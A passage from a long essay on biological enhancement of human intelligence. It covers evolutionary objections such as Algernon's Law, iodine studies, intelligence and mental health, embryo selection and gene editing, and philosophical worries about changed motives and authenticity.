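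Concentration drugs also seem to meet the challenge. Our ancestors had to watch for predators, while an office worker may need to look at a spreadsheet for hours. Bostrom and colleagues think that methylphenidate and amphetamine help with this kind of work but hinder more relaxed, wandering thought. This explanation is plausible, but it is easy to invent plausible explanations based on how our ancestors lived. There may also be several reasons why people didn't evolve to be more focused, and modern life may have removed only one.

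### Energy, birth and sleep

The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy. In newborns the share is about 60 per cent. A more active brain might not have been worth the extra food to a hungry hunter-gatherer. For someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day, a brain that used a quarter more energy would need about 100 more, roughly the amount in a banana. Bostrom and Sandberg reasonably think many people would accept that trade-off.

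Plenty of food may not prevent all the drawbacks of a larger brain, though. PJ Media quotes a report on guppies with unusually large brains. Their guts were smaller than normal, by 20 per cent in males and 8 per cent in females, and they had 19 per cent fewer young in their first clutch, even though their tanks had plenty of food. A growing body may divert resources from other organs to build a larger brain. If that also happened in people, a good diet in adulthood would come too late to help.

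Birth also limits brain size. A baby's head has to pass through a pelvis that must also suit walking upright, and difficult births used to kill many mothers and babies. Caesarean sections have relaxed this limit. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore see no evolutionary objection to a treatment that moderately increased brain growth before birth or slightly prolonged it afterwards. Growth after birth would avoid the limit set by the pelvis, but it would also prolong immaturity, which was far more dangerous for our ancestors than it is today.

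A treatment can meet the challenge and still achieve very little. The correlation between brain size and cognitive ability is about 0.33 in Bostrom and Sandberg's chapter and 0.4 in the 2021 version. Even if brain size caused all of this correlation, a brain one standard deviation larger would add only 5 or 6 IQ points. A gain of 30 points would require a brain five or six standard deviations above average, and delivery by caesarean could not make a brain that large safe for the child overall.

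The challenge is harder to answer for modafinil than for a brain that uses more energy. If people slept only to save energy, those with plenty of food could safely sleep less. But sleep has other functions that scientists don't fully understand, and Bostrom and Sandberg warn that sleeping less might cause worse problems than having to eat more. Bostrom and colleagues argue more firmly that, without knowing what people would lose, nobody can be confident that the challenge can be answered for modafinil. This caution applies mainly to people who use the drug to replace sleep. Someone who takes it in the morning after a full night's rest has less reason to worry about lost sleep, although it may have other side effects.

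### Harmful mutations that selection has not removed

Some people may be less intelligent than others partly because they carry more slightly damaged genes. New harmful mutations arise in every generation. Selection removes them slowly, because people who carry them have only slightly fewer children. A harmful variant settles at the frequency where selection removes copies as fast as mutation adds them, which geneticists call mutation-selection balance. If a single copy does harm, then

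frequency ≈ mutation rate / loss of fitness per copy

Suppose mutation damages a particular gene once in 100,000 copies, and each damaged copy lowers a person's fitness by 0.1 per cent. Damaged copies will make up about 1 per cent of all copies of that gene. If 1,000 genes like this affect the brain, the average person, who has two copies of each, will carry about 20 damaged copies.

If each damaged copy also lowers IQ by 1 point, repairing all of them would add 20 points for the average person. Only about one person in 500 million would be born with none. Yet these mutations would explain just 9 per cent of the variance in IQ, because most people carry a similar number. The figures are invented, but they show how a large gain could be available even though selection opposes every mutation involved. Selection hasn't eliminated them because new ones keep arising. Repairing them needn't have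 a downside, since the damaged copies weren't doing anything useful.

The evidence that this happens is strong for severe cases. Damage to any one of hundreds of genes can cause intellectual disability, and the mutation is often new in the affected child. In the general population, people with more rare mutations that disable important genes score slightly lower on cognitive tests on average, but the mutations found so far explain only a small part of the ordinary differences between people.

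Genetic studies have also linked many common variants to intelligence, each with a tiny effect. Mutation-selection balance explains these less well, because a clearly harmful variant should be rare. Some may do so little harm that chance affects how common they are more than selection does. Others may be common because they help with something else, and replacing them could lose that benefit. Nobody knows how much of the inherited variation each explanation accounts for, so the idea that people could become much more intelligent just by losing harmful mutations is plausible but unproven.

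Selection can even preserve a variant that causes serious disease. One copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against malaria, while two copies cause a potentially fatal anaemia. In 2006, Cochran, Hardy and Harpending proposed a similar explanation for why Gaucher's disease and several related conditions are unusually common among Ashkenazi Jews, suggesting that people with one copy of the variants are more intelligent.

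The evidence for this proposal is weak, though Hills and Hertwig treat it as established. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a finding that people with a mild form of Gaucher's disease often work in occupations associated with high IQ. But those patients have two copies of the variant, and the proposal is about people with one. The diseases could also have become common by chance in a population that was once small. A better test would compare carriers' IQs with those of their non-carrier siblings. The 2021 chapter keeps the sickle-cell example but omits this one.

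### Perhaps brains are just hard to improve

When kiba (2012) posted Gwern's essay to Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, under the title *Algernon's Law*, one reader replied that smart drugs fail for a simpler reason: "Medicine is hard." Someone with no mechanical training who tries to fix a car will probably ruin a few engines first, and we don't need a theory of evolution to explain that.

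If enhancements go wrong because scientists know too little about the brain, treatments for damaged brains should often fail too, even though they only try to restore what evolution produced. Bostrom and Sandberg themselves stress how often ordinary medicine goes wrong. Results should also improve as scientists learn more. If enhancements go wrong because of an evolved trade-off, even a well-understood drug will make something else worse. The stimulant trials fit the first explanation slightly better, since they mostly found small gains without clear average losses, but few of them tested thoroughly for losses.

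The explanations also overlap, since medicine may be hard partly because evolution has already made the easy improvements. A small random turn of a badly tuned dial will improve the sound about half the time. If uninformed changes to the brain nearly always make it worse, the brain must already be fairly well tuned, and natural selection is the obvious reason.

The Hacker News reader also remarked that nobody expects a computer to run faster on a higher voltage. Another reader pointed out that some computers do run faster, although they use more power. The enhancement is simple, and an owner with cheap electricity may be happy to pay for the extra power.

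### What the argument justifies

Algernon's Law is a good reason to ask for an explanation of any proposed gain. It can't show that gains are impossible, because some proposals have a good explanation. JanBrauner gives iodine supplements as a counterexample, and their benefit is easy to explain, since no mutation could enable the body to make a chemical element. His other counterexample, coffee, is weaker because it only makes people more alert, and the law is about major enhancements of intelligence.

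When nobody can explain why evolution didn't produce a change, Bostrom and Sandberg recommend great caution, especially about subtle side effects. They don't recommend giving up, because trials or long experience may still show that a treatment works.

Suppose that one in five proposed drugs works when there is a good answer to the evolutionary challenge, but only one in a hundred works when there isn't. Suppose also that a trial shows a benefit for 80 per cent of drugs that work and 5 per cent of drugs that don't. After one positive trial, a drug has an 80 per cent chance of working if there is a good answer and a 14 per cent chance if there isn't. A second, independent positive trial would raise the 14 per cent to 72 per cent. Neither trial would rule out a hidden harm unless the researchers had also looked for one.

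## General gains: repaired deficits and inherited differences

The clearest biological success in raising intelligence is correcting iodine deficiency. The thyroid needs iodine to make hormones that guide brain growth before birth, including where nerve cells settle and how they acquire the fatty sheaths that speed up their signals. Severe deficiency can cause cretinism, which combines profound intellectual disability with stunted growth and poor hearing. Milder deficiency can lower intelligence across a whole district without making anyone look ill. Most iodine in food comes originally from the sea, so deficiency was common in mountains and in inland areas where glaciers had scraped away the soil.

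### What iodine did

*Iodine and Mental Development of Children 5 Years Old and Under* (Bougma, Aboud and colleagues, 2013) pooled studies from places with and without enough iodine. Two randomised trials, in Peru and what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, gave women either iodised oil or a placebo. Children whose mothers received the oil scored 5 points higher in Peru and 12 points higher in Congo, an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, or about 10 IQ points. In eight non-randomised trials, the average gain was 7 points. The two randomised trials together included fewer than 160 children, and the Peruvian difference was not statistically significant, so the size of the benefit is much less certain than its existence.

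Timing seems to matter a lot. In Ecuador, children whose mothers received the oil before conception scored 84 on average, against 73 for similar children in an untreated community. When mothers received it between the fourth and seventh months of pregnancy, the averages were 72 and 69, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Giving iodine to older children has produced mixed results, and the gains look narrow. *Diet and the Developing Brain*, a review of nutrition in adolescence, covers four studies of iodine-deficient teenagers. Three reported gains in non-verbal IQ, though the control group in one of these seems to have got extra iodine too. There was little sign of improvement in working memory, verbal memory or mental control.

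The gain from iodine before birth is probably general, but the evidence is indirect. Most trials reported only total scores, so nobody can check whether the children improved most on the tests with the highest g-loadings. The better argument is that thyroid hormones affect the growth of the whole brain and severe deficiency damages nearly every mental ability, so correcting the shortage ought to improve nearly all of them.

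The largest study is a natural experiment. American companies began adding iodine to table salt in 1924. Army doctors in the First World War had recorded how many recruits had goitre, a swollen thyroid caused by lack of iodine, in each of 151 areas. Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2013), in *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency*, used these records to find the places where iodised salt should have helped most, then looked at more than two million men who enlisted in the Second World War.

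Test scores were unavailable for most of these men. But for much of the war the Air Forces took recruits with better scores than the Ground Forces did, so a rise in intelligence should have sent more men to the Air Forces. For men born just after iodisation, the chance of going there rose by 2.5 to 8.7 percentage points more in the quarter of areas with the most goitre than in other areas. The average chance was about 14 per cent.

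Feyrer and colleagues conclude that iodised salt raised IQ by about 15 points in these areas and by 3.5 points nationally, but their model of how the Army assigned recruits supports a wider range. Under that model, a 15-point rise should have increased a man's chance of joining the Air Forces by 4.1 percentage points. Their lowest estimate of the increase is 2.5 percentage points, which corresponds to a rise of only about 9 IQ points. Their highest is more than even a 30-point rise could explain, which they accept is implausible. They also found no effect on how long people stayed at school, which is surprising after so large a gain. The study is good evidence that iodine helped, but only weak evidence that the gain was exactly 15 points.

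Iodised salt also killed people. Some thyroids that had adapted to a long shortage produced far too much hormone when iodine suddenly became plentiful. Feyrer and colleagues estimate that this caused at least 10,000 extra deaths between 1925 and 1942, mostly among older people. This was a terrible side effect rather than a distortion, because the people who died were not the ones who had become more intelligent.

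### People who already have enough

The benefit seems to shrink as the shortage gets milder. In *Iodine Supplementation in Mildly Iodine-Deficient Pregnant Women*, Verhagen, Gowachirapant and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 514 women in Bangkok to take 200 micrograms of iodine or a placebo daily until they gave birth. At nearly six, the children in the iodine group scored up to 2 points lower on the four IQ measures, but none of the differences was significant. Only 157 children took these tests, so the margin of error was almost 5 points in either direction. The larger trial these women were part of, which also included women in India, found no benefit either.

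Observational studies are slightly more encouraging. *Maternal Iodine Status During Pregnancy and Child Neurodevelopment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that children whose mothers had low iodine scored 0.22 standard deviations lower on cognitive tests, or about 3 IQ points. But mothers who get less iodine may also differ in their own intelligence or in the homes they provide. The estimated benefit levelled off at an intake of roughly 150 to 300 micrograms a day, though the data were too limited to show that the levelling-off was real. Too much iodine can disrupt the thyroid.

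Correcting a deficiency is repair rather than enhancement, but the line between them depends on what counts as normal. In a valley where everyone lacks iodine, a treated child will be well above the local average. Repairing all of a person's harmful mutations would blur the line further, because it would restore genes to working order but produce a person unlike anyone who has ever lived.

Whether there is a shortage left to correct predicts a treatment's effect better than the label does. Iodine shows that a biological change can raise intelligence by perhaps 10 IQ points, far more than any drug has achieved in healthy adults, but this isn't evidence that people who grew up with a good diet are missing anything comparable.

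### Brains that already exist

Well-nourished people still differ a great deal in intelligence. About one person in 44 has an IQ above 130, and about one in 30,000 has an IQ above 160. These people's brains are made from ordinary human genes and ordinary food, so human biology allows a brain to be far more able than average. If these people are also healthy and sane, great ability doesn't require a serious loss elsewhere in the mind.

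If the ablest people alive really are all right, their existence is a better reply to the evolutionary case against a "supermind" than any theory about ancestral trade-offs, at least for enhancement up to their level.

Karpinski, Kinase Kolb and colleagues (2018), in *High intelligence*, surveyed 3,715 members of American Mensa, a society for people who have scored in the top 2 per cent on an intelligence test. About 27 per cent reported a mood disorder and 20 per cent an anxiety disorder, against roughly 10 per cent for each in the general population. The survey became the main support for the "hyperbrain" theory, the idea that very intelligent people have nervous systems that cannot properly relax.

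Mensa members are a poor sample of intelligent people because they have chosen to take a test and join a club. Parents and teachers often have a child tested because something is going wrong, and lonely people have more reason to look for company. Suppose 10 per cent of very intelligent people have a mood disorder, and that these people are three times as likely as the others to join. Then 25 per cent of members will have a mood disorder, even if intelligence does not cause it.

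*High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health disorders* (Williams, Peyre and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by using the UK Biobank, a health study of middle-aged and older volunteers who all had the chance to take the same cognitive tests. It compared 16,137 people at least two standard deviations above the population average in g with 236,273 people in the broad middle. The odds ratios below divide the able group's odds of having each condition by the average group's, so a figure under 1 means the able group had lower odds.

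| Condition | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| General anxiety | 0.69 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 |
| Social isolation | 0.85 |
| Any allergy | 1.13 |
| Eczema | 1.25 |
| Short sight | 1.93 |

The able group also reported fewer traumatic experiences, which may partly explain their lower rate of post-traumatic stress. Short sight is the most obvious drawback, though most people would accept needing glasses in exchange for 30 IQ points. Education explains little of it, since adjusting for education only reduced the odds ratio to 1.75. The study had too few cases of schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and anorexia to give reliable results for them. People took the tests in middle age or later, when an illness could already have lowered their scores and kept them out of the able group, making that group look healthier than it should.

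In *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders*, Nordmo, Sunde and colleagues (2025) compared the ability test results of 272,351 Norwegian men, taken at about 18 for compulsory military selection, with doctors' diagnoses when the men were 36 to 40. Almost 96 per cent of eligible men had attended selection, so the sample was close to the whole male population rather than a group of volunteers. In the lowest of nine ability bands, 30 per cent had a diagnosis of some mental disorder, compared with 10 per cent in the highest band, which contains roughly the top 4 per cent. The risk fell across the whole range of ability, with no sign of a rise at the top.

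The pattern also held between brothers, so family background can't be the whole explanation. Brothers still differ in many of their genes, so this doesn't show that making someone more intelligent would protect them. But if high ability greatly harmed mental health, these data should have shown it.

Bipolar disorder may be an exception. It was the only disorder in the Norwegian study that did not become clearly rarer as ability rose. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, a review of research on gifted young people, describes two long-running studies, from New Zealand and Sweden, that linked high ability to a greater risk of bipolar disorder. The review advises caution because neither study was designed to examine gifted people. The disorder is rare enough that even a doubled risk would leave most very able people unaffected, but it is serious enough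 that the possible link deserves further study.

Extremely able people could have good mental health and still not think well outside tests. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed several thousand Americans since 1971 who did exceptionally well on college entrance tests at about age 13. Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013), in *Who Rises to the Top?*, reported on 320 of them who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning. By age 38, 44 per cent had a doctorate. Even within the top 1 per cent, higher scorers have earned more doctorates and patents than lower scorers. Talent searches found these children, often with the help of ambitious parents, so ability doesn't explain all of their success. But there is no sign that extra ability stops helping, or becomes a hindrance, at some point.

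The stimulant trials don't conflict with this, because a stimulant changes the chemistry of a developed brain for a few hours, while inherited differences affect how the brain grows. Raising dopamine above its best level can make a person's thinking less flexible, but that is no reason to expect the same of someone with favourable genes. The existence of brilliant people also doesn't suggest that a tablet can make an ordinary adult brilliant.

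### Choosing between embryos

Twin studies attribute half or more of the variation in adult IQ to genetic differences. To find the variants responsible, researchers test each variant in the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people to see whether carriers score slightly higher. They then add up the tiny estimated effects of all the variants a person carries to get a polygenic score, a prediction of that person's IQ.

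Parents who have several embryos from in vitro fertilisation could use such a score to choose between them. If the score explains a share R² of the variance in IQ, then

expected gain = i × (15 × √R²) / √2

Here 15 × √R² is the standard deviation of predicted IQ in the population. The formula divides this by √2 because one couple's embryos differ less than strangers do. The number i is how many standard deviations above the embryos' average the highest-scoring one typically is, and for ten embryos it is 1.54. With a score that explains 10 per cent of the variance, the gain is 1.54 × 4.74 / 1.41, or about 5 IQ points.

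| Embryos | Score explains 5% | Score explains 10% | Score explains 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 11.9 |

Each additional embryo helps less than the last. Going from 10 to 100 embryos adds only about 3 points at 10 per cent accuracy, and few couples could ever produce 100.

The formula overestimates the gain because part of a score's accuracy comes from families rather than from the embryo's own genes. Parents with high scores tend to provide more books and better schools, so the score partly predicts a child's home. A couple's choice of embryo doesn't change the home it would grow up in. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* (Selzam et al., 2019) found that scores predicted cognitive traits about 60 per cent more strongly between families than within them. Dividing the estimate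 of 5.2 points by 1.6 leaves about 3 points.

A gain of 3 or 5 points is an average, and other influences on a child's IQ are much larger. The selected child would outscore a child from a randomly chosen embryo about 64 per cent of the time with a 5-point gain and about 59 per cent of the time with a 3-point gain. Some couples would have to use their second or third choice because not every embryo leads to a birth.

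The accuracy of the scores is disputed. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* reports that an existing public score explains more than 12 per cent of the variance. In 2025 Herasight, an American company that screens embryos, claimed to have a considerably better score that also predicted differences between siblings. Critics of embryo screening doubt that such scores work as well for individual families as for populations. The scores also work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original studies' participants, who were mostly European.

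Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure accuracy. Many large genetic studies rely on very short intelligence tests, which are unreliable. Suppose a genetic score explains 10 per cent of the variance on such a test. If 80 per cent of the test's variance reflects real ability, the score explains 12.5 per cent of the variance in that ability. If only 60 per cent does, the figure is nearly 17 per cent. This correction is reasonable, since parents care about ability rather than test results. But its size depends on how reliable researchers assume the test is, and a company selling embryo screening has an interest in the larger figure. The best check would be for outside researchers to apply the score to pairs of siblings whose data were not used to create it, and see how often it identified the sibling with the higher IQ.

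Even the favourable figures are far below the 30 to 50 points of strong amplification. Choosing once between embryos can give a small gain, which is probably general because the variants come from people who already do well across varied tests.

### Genes with more than one effect

Choosing an embryo for intelligence also affects which other traits the child is likely to have, because many genetic variants influence more than one trait. Geneticists describe this overlap with a genetic correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. A positive value means that variants linked to more of one trait tend to be linked to more of the other.

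Savage, Jansen and colleagues (2018), in *Genome-wide association meta-analysis in 269,867 individuals*, estimated these correlations for intelligence and found that most were favourable. The correlation was about −0.36 with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, −0.26 with Alzheimer's disease and −0.22 with schizophrenia, so selecting for intelligence should slightly reduce the risk of all three. The main exception was autism, at about 0.25. The common variants linked to autism tend to go with slightly higher intelligence, even though many autistic people have an intellectual disability. Rare, damaging mutations explain some of those cases.

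A rough calculation suggests that the pleiotropic link to autism would be barely noticeable in embryo selection but could become a serious distortion in a more ambitious programme. Suppose autism appears in the 1 per cent of people with the greatest underlying tendency to it, and that genes explain an equal share of the variation in that tendency and in IQ. Then each standard deviation of genetic gain in IQ would raise the tendency by 0.25 standard deviations. If the gains were obtained without regard to autism risk, a gain of 5 IQ points would increase that risk from 1 per cent to about 1.2 per cent, and a gain of seven standard deviations would increase it to about 28 per cent.

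In theory, selection could avoid this. A correlation of 0.25 means that most of the genetic influences on the two traits are separate. Someone who knew every variant's effects could select for intelligence while holding the genetic tendency to autism constant, and would lose only about 3 per cent of the gain. In practice, estimates of these effects are noisy. A larger problem is that this method protects only traits that researchers have measured in very large numbers of people. Nobody has a polygenic score for good judgement, so researchers would have no warning if a programme slightly damaged it.

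A genetic correlation also doesn't prove that the same gene directly causes both effects. For example, better-educated parents may be more likely to seek an autism diagnosis, which could create a link between the diagnosis and genes for intelligence. A correlation can also be near zero because some variants increase both traits while others increase one and reduce the other. The figures are a reasonable guide to small changes in the whole score, but a poor one to what any particular gene does.

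### How far the line extends

In Nautilus' *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, the physicist Stephen Hsu wrote that improving all the genes that affect intelligence at once would "very roughly" produce a gain of 100 standard deviations.

A simple model shows where such a number could come from. Suppose intelligence depends on 10,000 places in the genome, each person has two copies of each, and half of all copies in the population are the good version. The average person then has 10,000 good copies out of 20,000. Because the good and bad copies mostly cancel out, people differ little in their totals, with a standard deviation of about 71. Someone with 20,000 good copies would be 141 standard deviations above the average total. If genes account for half the variance in IQ, that is 100 standard deviations of IQ.

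On the usual scale this is an IQ of 1,600, which is meaningless as a ranking among real people. The figure is better read as a claim that ordinary human variation covers only a tiny part of the possible genetic range. That claim is plausible, but it doesn't follow that a person with every favorable genetic variant would be unimaginably intelligent, or that such a person could survive.

Benson-Tilsen's much more modest target is to create many people about seven standard deviations above average, a level that roughly one person in a trillion would reach under a normal distribution. He thinks such people could solve philosophical problems that nobody alive can solve in time, and calls going further "an unnecessary risk" because of the dangers of changing how humans develop.

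His caution is sensible, but seven standard deviations may already be too far for the existence argument to be very reassuring. In the same model, a gain of that size takes about 700 extra good copies, while the luckiest genome among eight billion people would have only about 450 more than average. The most able people alive owe their ability partly to luck in how they developed and grew up, so their genes are less exceptional than their abilities. A genome built for seven standard deviations would be well outside the range of any that has occurred naturally.

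Small effects that add up among ordinary people may not keep adding up out there. Let x be a person's genetic score, in standard deviations from the average, and suppose that their real ability is

ability = x − x²/20

| Genetic score | Forecast from adding up effects | Real ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.00 |
| 15 | 15 | 3.75 |

Nearly everyone has a score between −3 and 3, where the curve is almost a straight line. In this example, a straight line would explain 99.5 per cent of the genetic variation in ability, so even an excellent study of ordinary people might not detect the bend. Yet a person with a score of 10 would gain only half of what the line predicts, and raising her score further to 15 would reduce her ability.

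A real curve could bend for several reasons. Variants that each add a few connections between nerve cells may help separately but crowd the brain when hundreds occur together. Brain size is also limited because the head has to fit through the pelvis and blood has to reach every part of the brain. Some variants may help only because most people are short of something, and stop helping once the shortage is gone, as iodine does. The curve could instead bend upwards if good variants made each other more effective, and data from ordinary people can't show which would happen.

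Animal breeding is the best evidence that additive effects can move a trait far beyond its original range. Modern meat chickens weigh more than four times as much at eight weeks as a typical breed from the 1950s. The same breeding also left them prone to leg problems and heart failure. Breeders worked in small steps and could discard birds that did badly in each generation. Someone who designed a genome seven standard deviations from the average in one step would have no such chance, and might not discover a mistake until a child had been born with it.

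Forecasts of small gains are therefore the easiest to defend. A gain of one or two standard deviations would leave a person within a range that already includes many healthy people, and adding up known effects should be roughly accurate in that range.

### Editing embryos and adult brains

Gene editing could in principle go beyond choosing between the embryos a couple has. A tool such as CRISPR finds a particular DNA sequence and cuts or alters it. Doctors already use it to treat adults with sickle-cell disease, by removing blood-forming cells, editing them and putting them back. That treatment changes one gene in blood cells, which is much easier than changing hundreds of genes throughout a brain.

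Editing requires more precise genetic knowledge than selection. Neighbouring pieces of DNA are usually inherited together, so a variant can predict IQ just because it sits next to one that affects it. Choosing an embryo with the predictive variant usually brings the other along, but editing only the predictive variant would not change IQ. If each correct edit added 0.15 IQ points, as in the model above, and only one edit in three hit the right variant, a gain of 30 points would take 600 edits. If each edit had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing serious damage, 45 per cent of embryos would be seriously damaged at least once.

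Nobody can yet safely make hundreds of edits to an embryo. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the births of the first known gene-edited babies, in whom he had changed a single gene to try to protect them from HIV. The edits did not reproduce the natural protective variant, and some may not have affected all of the children's cells. In laboratory experiments, cutting embryos' DNA has sometimes destroyed large pieces of a chromosome.

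Benson-Tilsen prefers methods that avoid editing embryos directly. In one, scientists would edit stem cells in a dish, check the results, discard the failures, and turn a good cell into an egg or sperm. Another, which he calls iterated meiotic selection, would put cells through repeated rounds of the genetic shuffling that normally produces eggs and sperm, keeping the best each time. He calculates that selecting for ten standard deviations on a genetic score that explains about a ninth of the variance in IQ would raise IQ by 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

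That is less than half of his target of seven, so today's scores would not be good enough even if everything else worked. Applying the discount for prediction within families leaves about 31 points. The method also requires cells with the right chemical marks, which control which genes are active and which an embryo needs to develop normally. Nobody can reliably produce these marks in humans, and Benson-Tilsen identifies this as the main bottleneck.

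Editing adults would be harder still. An editor would have to get past the barrier that keeps most large molecules in the blood out of the brain, then reach billions of nerve cells, with some risk of damaging each cell it reached. Many of the relevant genes also do their work before birth or in childhood. Benson-Tilsen puts an "optimistic ceiling" of two or three standard deviations on adult editing, which is a guess. The iodine studies are a reason to guess lower, because an adult brain finished most of its growth decades ago, and in Ecuador even a delay of months seemed to matter. Iodized oil seemed to add 11 points there when mothers received it before conception, but it did little when they received it a few months into pregnancy.

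## Changed motives and unbalanced abilities

If one of these methods raised a malaria researcher's IQ by 30 points without making her ill, her motives might change, so that she lost interest in malaria and spent her days on chess. She might stay at the laboratory but feel that the quick, confident woman who works there isn't really her, which philosophers would call a loss of authenticity. Or she might still feel like herself and want what she always wanted, but now be able to design a dangerous virus while being no more careful than before.

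An intelligence test would not detect any of this. The first two worries mostly concern adults, because an embryo has no values or character to lose. The third applies to anyone with enhanced abilities, including a child who has had them from birth.

### Parts that fit one another

Yudkowsky, who also wrote Algernon's Law, argues in *Growing Up is Hard* (2009) that each part of the brain evolved alongside the others and works properly only while they behave normally. Strengthening one part therefore changes the conditions for all the rest, and may upset a person's emotions or goals even if the part itself works better.

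He expected each further change to be more dangerous than the last, because it would take the brain further from the conditions it evolved in. If five changes each carry a 10 per cent risk of harm, a person has a 59 per cent chance of getting through all five unharmed. If the risk rises in equal steps from 10 per cent for the first change to 50 per cent for the fifth, that chance falls to 15 per cent.

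Some of the harm might be too gradual to notice. Suppose a person's priorities each month correlate at 0.99 with those of the month before, and the shifts are random. She would notice almost no change from month to month, but the correlation with her original priorities would fall to about 0.55 after five years and 0.30 after ten. One reader of the essay found that the antidepressant Lexapro improved energy and mood but also led to pointless arguments, and thought that a less introspective person might have missed the connection.

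Yudkowsky's main example is Williams syndrome, caused by the loss of a small piece of chromosome 7. Children with it are extremely sociable and lack the normal fear of strangers. They often speak early and have large vocabularies, but may never learn basic arithmetic. Yudkowsky's explanation, taken from Terrence Deacon's book *The Symbolic Species*, is that the back of the cortex is unusually small in these children while the frontal lobes are spared. Signals from the front, including some social emotions, may therefore dominate. Yudkowsky inferred that enlarging a healthy person's frontal cortex could also upset the balance between front and back.

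The two cases differ, though, in whether the back of the cortex loses tissue. Suppose the front has 30 units of tissue and the back has 70. Shrinking the back to 50 raises the front's share to 37.5 per cent. Enlarging the front to 42 produces the same share but leaves all 70 units at the back. If proportions control sociability, both changes might make a person too trusting, but only the person with the smaller back region has an obvious reason to struggle with arithmetic.

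Readers of the essay raised other objections. One suggested that people with Williams syndrome become good at talking because it is the skill they can practise, though he admitted that practice would not explain a child's lack of fear. Another said their language is less impressive than it sounds, since they make certain grammatical errors and don't learn foreign languages faster than other people. The missing piece of chromosome also contains more than two dozen genes, some of which may affect fear directly. The syndrome is good evidence that one biological change can alter ability and emotion together, but weak evidence that brain proportions are the reason.

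A more general objection is that living systems are robust, and usually keep working when the amount of a chemical rises or falls. The reader who made this point added, though, that a robust brain would also resist deliberate attempts to improve it. Yudkowsky answered that evolution makes brains robust only against conditions they have often met. He cited psychosis, which he thought a slight chemical imbalance could cause. But the causes of psychosis are still uncertain, and most people stay sane despite wide differences in diet, sleep and drug use.

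Most highly able people have good mental health, which suggests that a brain can be far from average without being unbalanced. Their brains grew that way from the start, so the parts had years to adjust to one another. The brain of an embryo with many small genetic differences would have the same chance to adjust, but an adult brain with one enlarged region would have much less. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore most worrying for large changes to one part of an adult brain. One reader proposed enlarging or speeding up every part equally, but another pointed out that even this could disturb learning, because the timing of events in the outside world would stay the same.

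### When a change of values is corruption

Ordinary life changes people's values too. Teenagers lose interest in toys, and new parents care less about their careers. Another of Yudkowsky's readers observed that people are generally happy with such changes, because by their new standards the new values are better. But someone who had lost all empathy and didn't want it back would also be happy with the change, so being happy with a change afterwards is weak evidence that it was good. *Can self-validating neuroenhancement be autonomous?* discusses a similar problem with a character called Kelly, who acquires a new personality through neuroenhancement and then accepts it. Philosophers disagree about whether her acceptance is really her own.

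Asking the earlier self doesn't settle the matter either. In *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Davies imagines a young radical who fears becoming a ruthless capitalist like her father. She might reasonably try to prevent this, even though it would frustrate her older self. But a six-year-old boy who finds kissing disgusting should not get to decide that he will never marry.

Whether a change in motives distorts a person may depend on how it came about. A man who becomes less ambitious after nursing his dying father can say what he learned from it. If a drug had dulled his interest in everything, he could say only that he took it. But a depressed woman whose medication restores her interest in her children hasn't learned anything new either, and few people would say that the drug corrupted her.

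A better question is whether the change leaves a person able to judge it. The woman can remember her depression, compare it with how she feels now, and stop the medication if she prefers. Someone who has lost their empathy has lost part of what they would need to see what was wrong. This test is imperfect, because a person can keep all their faculties and still use them badly, but it identifies the changes that are hardest to correct.

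Occasional stimulant use passes this test fairly easily because the drug wears off. It can make a dull topic absorbing, but the next day the student can decide whether six hours of checking references were worth it. A permanent change would not give her that chance, so she would have to rely more on friends who had known her before, a written record of what she used to care about, and making the change in small steps.

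### Is there a true self to betray?

The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, expressed the worry about authenticity in its report *Beyond Therapy* (2003). *The Medicalization of Love* quotes the report's warning that people might ease their suffering at the risk of "undermining our true identity". The philosopher Carl Elliott had a similar concern about Prozac. He thought that even if it gave him a better personality, something about that would be troubling, because the personality wouldn't be his.

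David DeGrazia, another philosopher, replied that people partly create themselves. A shy woman may decide, based on her own values, that she wants to be more confident. If she succeeds, her confidence is her own achievement, whether she used therapy or a tablet. *The Medicalization of Love* similarly argues that sex, massage and shared adventures release dopamine and oxytocin, yet nobody thinks a couple who plan these things to improve their relationship are being inauthentic.

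*Memory Modification and Authenticity* calls the two views self-discovery and self-creation, and notes that few philosophers now hold either in its pure form. Self-discovery requires a fixed inner essence, and it is hard to say what that could be. Self-creation does not easily account for pressure from other people. A lawyer whose firm promotes only confident people may choose the tablet freely in one sense and still feel that the firm made the choice for her.

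Patients differ on whether psychiatric medication makes them feel more or less like themselves. Tess, a patient of Peter Kramer's whose case appears in *Resolved and unresolved bioethical authenticity problems*, had been abused as a child and was depressed. She did very well on Prozac and stopped taking it after nine months. Eight months later she felt herself slipping and told Kramer, "I'm not myself." But in *I want to live life, not just be in it!*, a set of interviews with people who had chosen to reduce or stop psychiatric medication, one man described his medication as a cap holding down who he really was. A woman said she had felt nothing for her children on hers, though she knew she loved them. Because these interviewees had chosen to cut down or stop, they were more likely than other patients to have disliked the drugs.

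Research in social psychology may explain the disagreement. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, people tend to count good traits, especially morally good ones, as part of someone's true self. When they ask whether a change is authentic, they may mostly be asking whether it is an improvement. This favours DeGrazia, because appealing to a true self adds little to the question of whether the change is good for the person. However, a woman who freely chooses a change can still lose something by it.

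### Agar's case against radical enhancement

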